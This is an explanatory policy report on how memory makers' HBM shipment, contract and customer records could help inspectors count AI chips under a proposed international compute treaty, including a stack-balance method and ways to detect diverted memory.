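# Memory makers' shipment and customer records as a way to monitor an AI compute treaty

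## What is high-bandwidth memory, and why would an AI treaty count it?

High-bandwidth memory (HBM) is computer memory built into almost every advanced AI chip. SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea and Micron in the United States make nearly all of it. Several groups of researchers have proposed international agreements that would limit AI development by tracking the chips it needs, and at least one draft would start the tracking at the factories that make HBM. No such agreement exists, but if governments wanted one, the memory makers' shipment and customer records might give inspectors a first estimate of how many AI chips the world is producing.

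An AI chip, or accelerator, is a processor package built to train or run AI models. Nvidia's graphics processing units (GPUs) are the best known, and Google designs its own, called TPUs. The package is the finished part, in which several pieces of silicon, called dies, share a common base. The logic dies do the arithmetic, using numbers held in the memory beside them.

High-bandwidth memory (HBM) matters because a fast processor spends much of its time waiting for data. *High-Bandwidth Memory* (Grunewald and Akula, 2026) compares an AI chip to a factory in which HBM is both the stockroom and the conveyor belt. Ordinary memory, known as DRAM, sits on separate chips and reaches the processor through fairly narrow channels on the circuit board. To make HBM, a manufacturer stacks DRAM dies, links them with tiny vertical connections through the silicon, and puts a logic die at the bottom to handle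 traffic with the processor. The finished unit, called a stack, sits right beside the processor, so the two can exchange data over many more channels at once and with less power.

SK Hynix produced the first HBM in 2013, working with the chip designer AMD. HBM went into a gaming processor in 2015 and an Nvidia data-centre chip in 2016. Today, Grunewald and Akula write, every major AI chip maker uses it, including China's Huawei. The amount per chip is also growing. Nvidia's B300 carries 288 gigabytes of HBM, about twice as much as its older H200, and memory made up roughly two-thirds of the component cost of leading AI chips by the end of 2025, according to *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026) by Epoch AI, a research group that estimates trends in AI hardware.

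### From the memory factory to the data centre

SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make the memory stacks, while the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC makes most of the logic dies. Both go to a packaging site, most often one of TSMC's, where a process called CoWoS (chip-on-wafer-on-substrate) places them side by side on a thin silicon wiring layer. The package is then tested and installed in a server, which goes to a data centre.

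Epoch AI estimates that TSMC makes the logic dies about 16 weeks before the finished chip ships and packages them about 8 weeks before. The memory must arrive by the time packaging begins, so a delivery of stacks gives at least about two months' notice of the AI chips that will contain them.

Because HBM starts out as a separate product, a government can regulate it separately, as the United States did in December 2024 when it restricted HBM sales to China. HBM also takes a much simpler route to packaging sites than finished AI chips take to their buyers. Stacks go from three main sellers to a small number of packaging sites, and the biggest buyers tend to have long relationships with their suppliers. Nvidia, for instance, signed a multi-year deal with SK Hynix in June 2026 (The Next Web, *Nvidia locks in SK Hynix for the AI memory race*). Customers buy Nvidia's finished chips from Nvidia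 itself, from server builders such as Dell or Super Micro, or through distributors that supply a scattered network of small resellers around the world. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) describes these sales channels and concludes that following the full paper trail of every chip through them is not feasible.

### Why a treaty would need a count

The most detailed draft treaty comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that wants governments to halt work towards superintelligent AI. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) would ban training runs that use more than 10^24 arithmetic operations (FLOP) and require supervision of runs above 10^22. It would also require any group of AI chips more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100s to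 be kept in a declared facility open to inspectors. Researchers use the H100, a chip from 2022, as a yardstick for computing power.

The figure of 16 is based on training time. Sixteen H100s, running at realistic efficiency, need about 7.3 days to reach the lower threshold and about two years to reach the upper one. Someone with an undeclared cluster of that size could train small models but would find a prohibited run impractical. With 16,000 hidden chips at the same efficiency, reaching the upper threshold would take less than a day, so the limits on training depend on an accurate count of chips.

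*Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* makes the same dependence explicit for checks on what chips are doing. As *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) argues, software and inspections that distinguish permitted work from prohibited work give high confidence only if virtually all the relevant clusters are under monitoring. Hence the need for compute accounting: a verified count of AI chips and their computing power, by owner and place. (Some writers use the phrase more narrowly, for a data centre's log of how it spent its chip-hours.)

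Inspectors could look for the data centres themselves, but this works only for big ones. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) finds that satellites can reliably spot facilities of about 10,000 H100s, which draw around 10 megawatts and need conspicuous cooling plant. At 1,000 H100s, the cooling equipment looks like a hospital's or a hotel's. At 100, the whole facility fits in a 12-metre container. The paper also cites Epoch AI's estimate that the world has 20.2 million frontier AI chips, of which researchers can trace 15.7 million to the company that owns them. Much of the remainder could probably be traced with more effort, but Koopmanschap and Barten still expect roughly a million chips to be unaccounted for.

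Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, recommend tracking chips rather than searching for data centres. Fewer than 20 plants make the most advanced AI chips, but there are tens of thousands of data centres, and new training methods may allow many small sites to work together as one large one. Shavit's *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023) proposes an early version of this idea, a directory of chip owners. Owners would update it when they resold or damaged a chip, and inspectors would check it by random sampling.

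A directory like this lists only the chips that somebody entered, so a separate production figure would help reveal omissions. Suppose manufacturers had built ten million chips and owners had registered nine million. The directory alone would look complete, but comparing it with the production figure would show that a million chips were unaccounted for. Memory records could contribute to that production figure, though they could not show where the missing chips had gone.

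Any such figure would begin as a declaration, a statement of quantities that a treaty requires a state or company to file. The draft by Scher and colleagues would require governments to declare the location, type and number of chips in every covered cluster within 120 days, with serial numbers where available, and to update the list at least every 90 days. There is plenty of precedent for such declarations. For example, parties to the 1922 Washington Naval Treaty exchanged inventories of their capital ships.

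Declarations can be false, so a treaty would also need audits, in which outsiders check the declaration against original records and physical stock. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) describes inspections under existing treaties that combine a site tour, a physical examination and a review of the facility's records. In the process Avellar and Grunewald describe for chip exports, an auditor would check that the parties and quantities agree across the invoice, purchase order and export licence, then match these documents to the carrier's tracking data, the bill of lading and the receiving warehouse's log.

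Avellar and Grunewald rate this kind of check as low in effectiveness when it stands alone, because companies can forge documents or hide behind obscure corporate structures. Inspecting the goods is better but not foolproof. In a 2026 US case, prosecutors allege that three men affiliated with Super Micro staged non-working replica servers with serial-number stickers to stand in for machines already smuggled to China. Avellar and Grunewald are writing about exports, where the opponent is typically a smuggler, but a treaty inspector might face a government, which could pressure a company to produce a consistent set of false records.

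### What the published proposals say about memory

Scher and colleagues explicitly include HBM in their treaty text. Under Article VI, monitoring of chip production "will start with fabrication" of both HBM and logic chips, followed by testing, packaging and assembly. AI chip production must stop at any plant that inspectors cannot monitor. In notes on the article, Scher and colleagues call monitoring HBM production, logic fabrication and the later steps "a good start" because the supply chain is narrow and hard to copy in secret. They add that a large HBM capacity is one feature an inspector could use to tell an AI chip from, say, a phone chip.

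The draft leaves the monitoring methods, and even the definition of a production facility, to an annex that nobody has written. A separate appendix, on locating existing chips, calls for several years of sales records from chip companies such as Nvidia, AMD and Huawei and from server builders such as Dell. It suggests that international inspectors could check samples of these records instead of reading them all. The appendix does not name the memory makers, even though the draft would have inspectors monitor their factories.

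*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) proposes a global "pause button" on AI training. Chip manufacturers, fabrication plants and semiconductor suppliers would report production volumes, technical specifications and sales records to an international registry. Inspectors would conduct regular and surprise audits, comparing the entries with factory output logs, customs papers and the purchase data of large cloud companies. A memory maker could plausibly count as a "supplier", but the detailed registration duty falls on manufacturers of high-performance AI chips. The proposal's list of sensitive components and tools includes the equipment for producing HBM, but not shipments of HBM itself.

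Scher and Thiergart cover a wider range of methods in less depth. These include a register of production facilities, documents that track components from firm to firm, and inventory audits at chip plants. They guess that a system for tracking raw materials and components would take one to three years to set up, assuming political will comparable to that behind the American response to the September 11 attacks. They leave the details "to future work" and have low confidence in most of their estimates.

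Koopmanschap and Barten compare eight proposals, including the three above. Six include some form of chip production tracking, but the comparison has no separate category for memory or for suppliers' accounts. Koopmanschap and Barten name the three HBM makers and argue that such concentration makes it feasible to monitor new chips or, in the worst case, to halt production altogether. This claim covers only technical feasibility. Their analysis sets aside "legal, commercial, and sovereignty frictions", which they acknowledge may become obstacles before the technical limits do.

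That exclusion matters a lot for memory makers' records. Counting boxes leaving a factory is not especially hard, but a technical analysis leaves out questions such as whether Samsung could lawfully give a foreign inspector its customer list and what it would demand in return. None of these four proposals specifies which documents a memory maker would file, in what units, how often, or who would check them.

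### Why count memory and not logic

One reason for a treaty to count HBM is that few companies sell it. Grunewald and Akula put the three leading makers' share of HBM wafer production at 97% in early 2026, with Chinese manufacturers still some years behind. But TSMC has about 90% of advanced logic fabrication, so concentration alone would not favour counting memory over logic chips, and the stronger argument concerns who buys the memory.

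According to Epoch AI, the four largest AI chip designers (Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon) consumed over 90% of the world's HBM by value in 2025. They used only about 12% of its advanced logic, since the same production lines also make chips for smartphones, PCs and networking equipment. Any HBM sold is therefore very likely to end up in an AI chip, while advanced logic wafers most likely go into other products.

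A discrepancy should be easier for an inspector to spot in HBM sales than in sales of advanced logic. Epoch AI puts the relevant supply of advanced logic at 3.2 to 3.5 million wafers, of which the four designers' share would be roughly 400,000. If 5% of that share went missing, that would be 20,000 wafers, far fewer than the 300,000-wafer uncertainty in the total. For HBM, 5% of the four designers' share is about 4.5% of the whole market, or some $1.4 billion of product. Audited books would reduce the uncertainty in both cases, but an inspector working from logic sales would still have to separate the AI orders from everything else.

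Epoch AI estimated these shares without using the memory makers' records. It inferred the number of chips sold mainly from company revenues, multiplied by the memory in each chip, and compared the result with Micron's published market size. It measured HBM in dollars, not stacks. It also left out any parts that Google and Amazon held in stock, so it probably underestimated their consumption. Such errors could change the 90% figure by a fair amount, but they are unlikely to close the gap between 90% and 12%.

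The remaining tenth of HBM may also go to AI. The four designers had a smaller share in 2024 because Chinese companies were buying heavily, and Huawei also puts HBM in AI chips. A treaty would rely on the more general fact that manufacturers make HBM almost exclusively for AI. Counting HBM would still miss chips that don't use it.

Packaging is the closest alternative to memory for counting chips. On Epoch AI's yearly estimate, the four designers used over 90% of CoWoS capacity in 2025, although their share had fallen to roughly 80–85% as TSMC expanded. Packaging is also one step closer to the finished chip. But TSMC does not publish its packaging capacity, and packaging records would come largely from that one company in Taiwan, whose diplomatic status already complicates any treaty. Memory records would come from three competing companies in two other countries. Logic may become a better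 guide than it is now, since Epoch AI expects AI to take a growing share of advanced wafers as Nvidia's next generation of chips, Rubin, moves to a newer manufacturing process.

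## What do the memory makers know about who buys their HBM?

A memory maker knows which company bought each batch of HBM, how many stacks the order contained and where it shipped them. It usually also knows which AI chip the memory is for, because customers test HBM with a particular chip before buying it in bulk. It knows much less about what happens after the stacks reach the packaging site, and its sales records do not show who ends up owning the finished chips.

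The investor filings and earnings calls of SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron describe how they sell memory, but the companies do not publish their order forms or delivery notes. This paperwork is probably much like that of any large supplier of industrial parts.

### Before the order

Suppose Nvidia wants 120,000 stacks of HBM4, the current generation, from SK Hynix for its Rubin chips. The order is invented, but the steps are real. Nvidia has to approve the memory, or "qualify" it, before buying it in volume. SK Hynix sends samples, Nvidia tests them with its processor, and SK Hynix fixes whatever fails. SK Hynix says in its *Prospectus* (2026), filed for its US share offering in July, that HBM customers often insist on "rigorous testing and approval processes".

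Each maker has to qualify separately. The Next Web reported that all three had qualified by June 2026 for Vera Rubin, the Nvidia platform that uses the Rubin chip. Micron (2026) announced that month that it was shipping HBM4 in high volume for its "lead customer's platform" and had sent qualification samples to multiple end customers.

A qualification file would typically contain the memory's part number, the sample shipments, the test results and the chip the customer tested it with. The chip's identity is the most useful item for an inspector because it connects a memory product to a particular AI chip before mass production begins. SK Hynix finished sending customers samples of the next version, HBM4E, in the second quarter of 2026, while Samsung and Micron expect to produce theirs in volume in 2027. An inspector could therefore learn about a new chip from these files many months before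 it appears in any data centre.

Memory makers' records are weaker evidence of where HBM ends up than of who buys it. A buyer could qualify a standard stack for one chip and later use it in another. That should be harder with custom HBM, in which the logic die at the bottom of the stack takes over some of the processor's functions. A custom stack built for Google's chips, for example, would presumably be of little use to anyone else.

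Once Nvidia has approved the memory, SK Hynix has to decide how much of it to allocate to Nvidia. Allocation matters a great deal at the moment because HBM is scarce. In October 2026, SK Hynix said that customers were requesting more than twice as much HBM as it could supply (권 and 박, *SK하이닉스 "2029년까지 D램·HBM 완판…5년 넘는 계약도 요청"*, 2026). In the example, Nvidia might have asked for 250,000 stacks and been allocated 120,000.

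The allocation plan would show each customer's share of planned output, by product and period. An inspector should prefer it to the customers' own requests and forecasts, which are not binding. SK Hynix warns in its prospectus that customers who expect a shortage may order early, build up stock and then cancel. An inspector who added up requests during a shortage would therefore count many chips that will never be made.

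### From purchase order to return

Nvidia orders HBM by issuing a purchase order. Purchase orders normally give the part number, quantity, price, delivery date, and billing and shipping addresses. SK Hynix tells investors that it typically settles quantities and prices with the customer at the time of purchase, and that key customers may still reduce, delay or cancel their orders.

A customer's order may not go to Korea at all, because SK Hynix sells mainly through subsidiaries in the United States, Europe, China, Japan, India, Taiwan, Singapore and Hong Kong. Samsung also signs multi-year memory contracts through its overseas subsidiaries (박, 2026, *삼성전자, 3분기 누적 매출 500조 돌파…반도체 매출 314% 급증*). An inspector might therefore need access to the customer's paperwork in one country and the factory's production records in another.

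When the stacks leave the factory, the maker creates a packing list and a delivery note. These would normally show the product, the number of units, the batch or lot numbers and the destination, in this case a TSMC packaging site in Taiwan. The carrier and the customs authorities hold their own records of the shipment. The best proof of arrival in the maker's files is probably a receipt signed at the packaging site.

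The invoice goes to Nvidia, not to TSMC, so an inspector who sorted the stacks by billing address would place all 120,000 in the United States when they were in Taiwan. SK Hynix's published accounts have a similar limitation. They attribute 64.7% of revenue in the first quarter of 2026 to the United States and only 8.5% to Asia outside China and Korea. But that split depends on which subsidiary made the sale and covers every product SK Hynix sells, so it shows very little about where the HBM went.

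Returns complicate the count further. SK Hynix normally offers a multi-year warranty and will repair or replace defective items, take them back or credit the customer. If Nvidia rejected 1,000 stacks and SK Hynix replaced them, the delivery notes would add up to 121,000 stacks while the invoices might still show 120,000. A credit could reduce the bill without any stack going back to Korea.

To correct a count of HBM stacks for returns, an inspector would need the individual return records, with quantities and part numbers, because financial totals are not detailed enough. At the end of August 2025, Micron had set aside $1.19 billion for payments it expected to owe customers, up from $718 million a year earlier, according to edgar.tools' *Revenue and Customer Contract Liabilities* (2025), which reproduces part of the company's annual filing. That sum combines returns with price adjustments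 across all of Micron's products.

### Can a maker trace a single stack?

A lot number identifies a batch that went through production together, so it would let an inspector confirm that a delivery to TSMC came from a particular factory run. Showing that a particular stack is inside a particular chip would require the maker to give every stack its own serial number and someone at the packaging site to record which chip each one went into.

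SK Hynix's public account of its sales and warranty terms does not mention lot or serial numbers, but memory makers have a strong reason to keep them. Patel, Xie and Bennett (2025) report in *Scaling the Memory Wall* that HBM failures are the leading cause of GPU failures in large data centres. A supplier facing warranty claims on such expensive parts would want to know which production run the faulty ones came from.

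That makes tracing by batch likely, but it is not evidence that a maker can connect every stack to a customer's order, or that it keeps the connection for years. Treaty negotiators could reasonably assume that the records trace a batch as far as the packaging site, and ask the makers to demonstrate any finer tracing. Batch records would be enough for a yearly total, but serial numbers would matter if inspectors wanted to open a suspicious chip and find out where its memory came from.

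### The buyer, the designer and the owner

The customer named on an HBM invoice may be the chip's designer or a firm that helps the designer. Nvidia designs its own GPUs and contracts for their memory. Google and Meta have worked with Broadcom, which helps other firms turn their chip designs into products. Patel and colleagues count the HBM for Google's and Meta's chips as part of Broadcom's demand. Amazon buys its HBM directly to save money. The table below shows the usual arrangement for three well-known chips.

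| Chip | Buyer of the HBM | Delivery address | Chip designer | Typical final owner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia GPU | Nvidia | Packaging site, usually TSMC's | Nvidia | A cloud company, AI developer or government |
| Google TPU | Broadcom | Packaging site, usually TSMC's | Google, with Broadcom | Google |
| Amazon Trainium | Amazon | Packaging site, usually TSMC's | Amazon | Amazon |

For Amazon, a memory maker's customer list comes close to identifying the owner of the chips. For Broadcom, the list alone would not distinguish memory for Google from memory for Meta, although the qualification files or part numbers probably could. The memory maker can see that Nvidia bought 120,000 stacks but has no reason to know whether the resulting GPUs went to Microsoft, a start-up or a reseller in Singapore. That information would be in Nvidia's own sales records.

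Memory makers' staff know more about customers than the invoices contain. SK Hynix assigns staff to key customers and works with those customers while they develop their products. These staff might well know how many chips a customer plans to build and which cloud company has ordered them. But that knowledge is recorded in meeting notes and forecasts, which are harder to audit than deliveries, and confidentiality clauses may cover much of it.

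Sales through distributors are harder to follow. A distributor buys memory from several makers, keeps it in stock and resells it, so the maker's records may end with the sale to the distributor. SK Hynix still uses distributors for some customers and regions, though its sales subsidiaries now rely on them much less. Most HBM is probably sold directly, since its main buyers are a few very large companies. None of the three makers publishes the share of HBM it sells through distributors.

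SK Hynix's credit policy suggests that it may keep little information on distributors. It divides customers into strategic, core and local accounts. The chief financial officer reviews every strategic customer at least once a year. Distributors and smaller manufacturers are local accounts, which must pay in cash and usually get no credit beyond the collateral they put up. These terms protect SK Hynix from bad debts, so it has less reason to investigate a small buyer's business. A treaty inspector might worry most about small, unfamiliar buyers.

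In August 2025, Patel and colleagues reported that HBM under US export restrictions was still reaching China through a network of intermediaries. The memory travelled inside GPU packages, and buyers in China could desolder the stacks and reuse them. In a case like this, the memory maker's records could be completely accurate and still not identify the final user.

### The 2026 supply agreements

A memory shortage has led the makers to sign more long-term agreements (LTAs), multi-year contracts that reserve output for a named customer. They now typically run for five years, but the three companies' terms differ, as 박 explains in *삼성·SK·마이크론의 '메모리 5년 계약' 시대의 다른 셈 법* (2026).

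Samsung uses rolling contracts. An agreement that runs to 2030 can be extended next year to 2031, so about five years always remain. Customers make advance payments, and Samsung had received about a quarter of these by August. Standard products have a minimum price. Samsung had signed five leading data-centre customers by the end of July, according to Wang (2026) in *Samsung signs five-year memory deals as chip shortage stretches to 2028*. By late October it had ten large customers under contract and was negotiating with ten more, according to 권 (2026) in *삼성전자 "내년 HBM 완판…메모리 장기계약 10곳 추가 협상"*.

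By the same time, SK Hynix had agreements with 14 customers, including large cloud companies. The agreements usually last five years, and some customers have asked for longer. Prices follow the market within a range that SK Hynix negotiates with each customer, and deposits give customers a reason to turn their purchase plans into orders.

Micron calls its contracts strategic customer agreements. It had signed 16 by June 2026, according to Platform Aeronaut's *MU 3Q26 transcript* of Micron's earnings call. Four were with very large customers and three with medium-sized ones. The other nine were with smaller automotive companies, as Fortune (2026) reported. The automotive agreements generally last three years and the others typically five, from 2026 to 2030.

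These are take-or-pay contracts, in which the customer commits to a volume and owes money even if it does not collect the goods. Micron has secured $22 billion in financial commitments, about $18 billion in cash deposits and $4 billion in letters of credit. It also told investors that its agreements set a legally enforceable minimum of $100 billion in revenue, according to S&P Global (2026). In the August comparison, 박 attributes that minimum to 14 of the 16 agreements.

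The headline figures mostly combine HBM with ordinary DRAM and with NAND flash, the memory used for storage.

| Maker | Figure | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Samsung | Target of 60–70% of 2030 capacity under long-term contracts | DRAM and NAND |
| Samsung | 2027 supply sold out | HBM only |
| SK Hynix | Over 50% of 2027 and 2028 capacity under contract | Total capacity, not HBM alone |
| SK Hynix | Effectively sold out through 2029, counting demand still under discussion | DRAM and HBM |
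| SK Hynix | 2027 volumes and prices settled with main customers | HBM only |
| Micron | About 20% of DRAM volume and a third of NAND volume under contract over the agreements' term | DRAM and NAND |
| Micron | Minimum revenue of $100 billion | All memory in the agreements |

A company can sign one of these agreements without buying any HBM. People in the industry believe that Samsung's first five customers were Amazon, Microsoft, Google, Meta and Oracle. If so, Oracle is probably reserving memory and storage for its servers, while the HBM it uses arrives inside GPUs whose makers bought the memory. An inspector who assumed that every signatory buys HBM might count some memory twice.

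The HBM terms that Samsung and SK Hynix have announced cover a single year. Both said in October that they had settled supply for 2027. Those annual HBM schedules, with quantities by customer and product, would be more useful for monitoring a treaty than the much larger five-year totals.

### Why a contract does not prove a delivery

An inspector can learn from a signed contract what deliveries to expect. If SK Hynix had agreed to supply 120,000 stacks but its delivery notes added up to 90,000, the inspector would have a good reason to ask what happened to the rest, though there could be several innocent explanations.

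Under a take-or-pay contract, Micron can collect its money without shipping anything if the customer does not want the memory, so a payment does not show that memory changed hands. Micron's accounts distinguish payment from shipment. In fiscal 2025 it recognised $778 million in revenue from shipments for which it already held prepayments or similar obligations at the start of the year. For an inspector, that revenue entry is better evidence than the original deposit, because it depends on goods having shipped.

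The contract may also leave the number of stacks open. SK Hynix said in October that some customers were moving from stacks of 12 DRAM dies to stacks of 8, so that they could build more AI chips from a limited supply. As 권 reported in *SK하이닉스 "HBM 12단→8단 하향은 공급 부족 때문…고객 주문 2배"* (2026), the same amount of memory requires more stacks if they are shorter. The 120,000 stacks in the example would contain 1.44 million DRAM dies at 12 dies each, and the same dies would make 180,000 stacks of 8. Either delivery would satisfy a contract that specified only the total memory capacity.

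Contracts in dollars are even less precise. Makers and customers usually renegotiate prices every year or half-year, within agreed limits. In the first quarter of 2026, SK Hynix's average DRAM price rose by around 65% from the previous quarter, while the number of bits it sold stayed flat. Someone watching only revenue might have concluded that it was shipping far more memory.

Shipments can exceed the contracts too. Micron's $100 billion is a minimum, and SK Hynix has committed only a little over half of its capacity for 2027 and 2028. An inspector who looked only at long-term agreements would miss anything the makers sold outside them. The inspector should use delivery records to count what left the factory, and could check the packaging sites' records to confirm that the stacks arrived.

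### What the public can already see

Company filings show how much the makers depend on their largest customers, but not how many HBM stacks those customers receive. SK Hynix reports that its largest customer, which it does not name, provided 23.9% of revenue in 2025, and that its top two, also unnamed, provided 14.8% and 12.4% in the first quarter of 2026. The largest customer in 2025 was probably Nvidia, but the percentages include ordinary DRAM and NAND, so even a confirmed name would not show how much HBM it bought.

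Samsung's published report for the third quarter of 2026 lists its five main customers as Alphabet, Amazon, Apple, Hong Kong Techtronics and Supreme Electronics, which together accounted for about 24% of sales. Those sales include phones and televisions as well as memory. The last two companies on the list are distributors, so their names don't identify who finally used the goods. Nvidia is not listed, although it buys HBM from Samsung.

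Micron's June 2026 results announcement does not name its HBM4 "lead customer" and reports revenue for four business units, with no separate figure for HBM. On the earnings call, Micron said its HBM4 revenue to date had passed $1 billion, but that figure does not show who bought the HBM4 or in what quantities.

The public has to rely on analysts' estimates of each maker's share of Nvidia's HBM supply. In June 2026, The Next Web reported analysts' estimates that SK Hynix had 60–70% of the HBM4 volume for Vera Rubin and Samsung 25–30%, with Micron supplying the rest, which would be between 0% and 15%.

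The split may have changed since then. SK Hynix had 56.4% of worldwide HBM revenue in the first quarter, according to figures from the research firm IDC in SK Hynix's prospectus. By October the investment bank Bernstein estimated that Samsung had overtaken it in the third quarter, as 권 and 박 noted. This makes the June estimates seem less reliable but does not overturn them, because total HBM revenue includes sales to customers other than Nvidia. SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron could each use their shipping records to work out how much HBM they delivered for Nvidia's chips.

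## How would a count of memory stacks become a count of AI chips?

An inspector who knows how many stacks the memory makers shipped can work out the largest number of AI chips that could be made with them. If the makers shipped 8.4 million stacks and every chip used eight, that would be enough for 1.05 million chips. The true number would be lower, because packaging sites spoil some stacks and keep others in stock. The inspector could subtract those stacks and the ones in declared chips, then ask what happened to the rest.

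This calculation is a stack balance. For one model of chip over one period, it would be:

> unexplained stacks = stacks shipped − (working chips × stacks per chip ÷ packaging yield) − inventory growth

Packaging yield is the share of packages that work. Dividing the memory in working chips by this yield gives the memory a site had to use to make them. If 96 of every 100 packages work, the site needs about 104 sets of stacks to finish 100 chips. The formula is an illustration and doesn't come from a treaty proposal, but Epoch AI also divides by packaging yield when it estimates HBM use from public information.

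### Who holds the figures

The memory makers know how many stacks they shipped. An inspector would correct their delivery totals for returns and replacements, then check them against the packaging sites' receipts.

The packaging sites know how many working chips they finished, and the chip designers who pay for the work should have the same number. Inspectors need to count these chips when they pass their final test, because a designer may not sell them for months. Epoch AI cites a Reuters report that Nvidia had around 700,000 H200 chips in stock at the end of 2025. Each H200 has six stacks, so an inspector who counted only sales would have found at least 4.2 million stacks missing. New US export restrictions in April 2025 also left Nvidia with an estimated 600,000 to 700,000 finished H20s, a weaker chip made for China.

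The designer decides how many stacks go into each chip, and the product name is not always enough to determine the number. According to *Should the US Sell Hopper Chips to China?* (2025), a report from the US think tank IFP, the H100 has five stacks and the H200 has six around the same logic die. But *Otus Supercomputer* (2025), which documents a research machine, describes a version of the H100 with six stacks and 94 gigabytes of memory instead of the usual 80.

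Public specifications can also be inconsistent. Nvidia's technical article on the B300 lists eight stacks of 12 dies each, but a correction note at the end gives the number of stacks as 12. The width of the memory connection suggests that eight is right. The six stacks in the Otus chip share a 6,144-bit connection, or 1,024 bits each, and at that width the B300's 8,192-bit connection would serve eight stacks.

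Errors in the number of stacks per chip could hide a lot of memory. If a designer declared 100,000 six-stack chips as eight-stack chips, then at 96% yield the balance would count about 208,000 unused stacks as used, enough for 26,000 more eight-stack chips.

The packaging site can also calculate its yield by comparing the number of packages it starts with the number that pass. When a package fails, its memory is normally lost along with its logic dies. Epoch AI estimates a yield of 95–99% for CoWoS-S, the more mature version of TSMC's packaging process. TSMC uses CoWoS-S for Google's TPUs, Amazon's Trainium and Nvidia's Hopper generation (the H100, H200 and H20). Nvidia's newer Blackwell generation, which includes the B300, needs a more complex version, CoWoS-L. CoWoS-L yields started lower and improved through 2025, but Epoch AI still assumes they are below those of CoWoS-S.

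Inventory in this formula means stacks that are not yet part of a finished chip, whether they are loose in a warehouse or in packages still in production. They may belong to the chip designer or to a partner such as Broadcom, so an inspector might need to visit several companies. Inventory excludes finished chips in storage because the formula already counts them as working chips.

Only the change in inventory affects the balance. A warehouse that holds two million stacks at both the start and end of the year makes no difference, though inspectors would need a thorough stocktake at the start to know that its stock hadn't changed.

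For several chip models, the inspector would calculate the memory used by each and add the results. Keeping a separate balance for each memory product would be better, because an apparent surplus of an older kind of stack could otherwise cancel out a shortage of the newest kind.

### The eight-week lag

Epoch AI allows eight weeks between packaging and sale, but the gap could be as long as 16 weeks for HBM. Its model assigns two-thirds of the memory in a quarter's chips to the previous quarter and one-third to the same quarter.

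When production is growing quickly, ignoring this lag can make memory seem to be missing. Suppose a designer sells 250,000 eight-stack chips in one quarter and 300,000 in the next. Under Epoch AI's rule, the memory that packaging sites use in the first quarter goes into a third of that quarter's chips and two-thirds of the next quarter's, or about 283,000 chips. If the inspector compared that memory with the 250,000 chips sold in the first quarter, about 278,000 stacks would seem to be missing, assuming a 96% yield.

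This problem is much smaller over a full year, because only stacks from the weeks at either end can be counted in the wrong period. Dated records would remove most of what remains, because the inspector could compare the stacks that arrived at a packaging site with the packages the site started and finished, without guessing when it made the chips that were sold later.

### A worked example

The figures in this example are invented. In one year, the memory makers ship 8.4 million stacks. Packaging sites make 1 million working chips with 8 stacks each, at a yield of 96%, and inventories grow by 50,000 stacks.

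| Item | Stacks |
|---|---|
| Shipped | 8,400,000 |
| Used to make 1 million working chips (8,000,000 ÷ 0.96) | 8,333,333 |
| Added to inventory | 50,000 |
| Unexplained | 16,667 |

The unexplained stacks are only 0.2% of shipments, but they are enough for about 2,080 chips, or 2,000 after the usual packaging losses. Even if each chip were no faster than an H100, a cluster of them would be more than 100 times the limit of 16 H100s that Scher and colleagues propose for undeclared chips.

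However, the inspector could not conclude that anyone had built such a cluster, because the gap would disappear if the true yield were 95.8% instead of 96%.

At a yield of 95%, making the million chips would take about 8,421,000 stacks. That is 87,700 more than at 96%, enough for nearly 11,000 chips. The balance would then be minus 71,000 stacks, meaning the sites had used and stored more memory than they received, so at least one of the declared figures would have to be wrong.

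A dishonest site could exploit this sensitivity by understating its yield. If it achieved 96% but declared 95%, an inspector who believed it would write off as scrap 87,700 stacks that the site could have used in secret chips. That one false figure could hide a large cluster, though the site would need to make its other figures consistent with it.

As a rule of thumb, one percentage point of yield is worth about 1% of chip production. At ten million chips a year, a one-point error could hide the memory for roughly 110,000 chips. The error can also build up. If a shipment is recorded in the wrong quarter, the error usually cancels out in the next one, but a site that overstates its losses by the same amount every year can keep diverting memory. In this example, five years of diversion would supply enough memory for about 550,000 chips.

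Published yield estimates are too imprecise for this purpose. Epoch AI puts the yield for CoWoS-S at 95–99%, and across that range the number of stacks needed for the million chips varies by about 340,000, roughly 20 times the gap the inspector is trying to explain.

### Counting the scrap

Inspectors could count the failed packages instead of relying on a declared yield. At 96% yield, the sites in the example would have started about 1,041,700 packages and scrapped 41,700. At 95%, they would have scrapped 52,600. If they declared 95% when the true yield was 96%, they would be nearly 11,000 failed packages short of the number their declaration implied.

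The inspector could then replace the yield calculation with two counts:

> unexplained stacks = stacks shipped − stacks in working chips − stacks in scrap − inventory growth

For this to work, the sites would have to keep their scrap until inspectors had seen it. Scher and Thiergart propose records of the transfer and storage of chip components, and chip plant inspections that include cameras and employee interviews. The same measures could cover a locked scrap store. US export rules already involve comparing the stacks sent to certain packaging sites with those that come back in finished packages, so some companies may be keeping similar records.

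A scrapped package with a broken logic die might still have eight good memory stacks, which someone could desolder and reuse. A treaty would therefore need to require the destruction of failed packages, with inspectors watching or reviewing a recording.

Inspectors would also need to check that the packages had failed. A site could label working chips as scrap and remove them later, or fill the store with dummies. Prosecutors allege that men affiliated with Super Micro similarly used replica servers. Testing a random selection of failed packages would make either deception riskier, and opening a few would show whether those contained real memory.

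The site's yield does not cover every loss. A stack may fail a test before the site attaches it, and a finished chip may fail after it leaves for another company's factory. Designers can also disable the faulty parts of a chip and sell it as a cheaper model, and these chips should be counted as working. The declaration would need a separate entry for each of these outcomes so that two companies do not report the same loss.

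### Estimating HBM use from outside

The closest public equivalent of a stack balance is the model Epoch AI uses to estimate how much HBM the four largest chip designers used in each quarter of 2024 and 2025. Epoch AI's *AI chip components documentation* describes the method.

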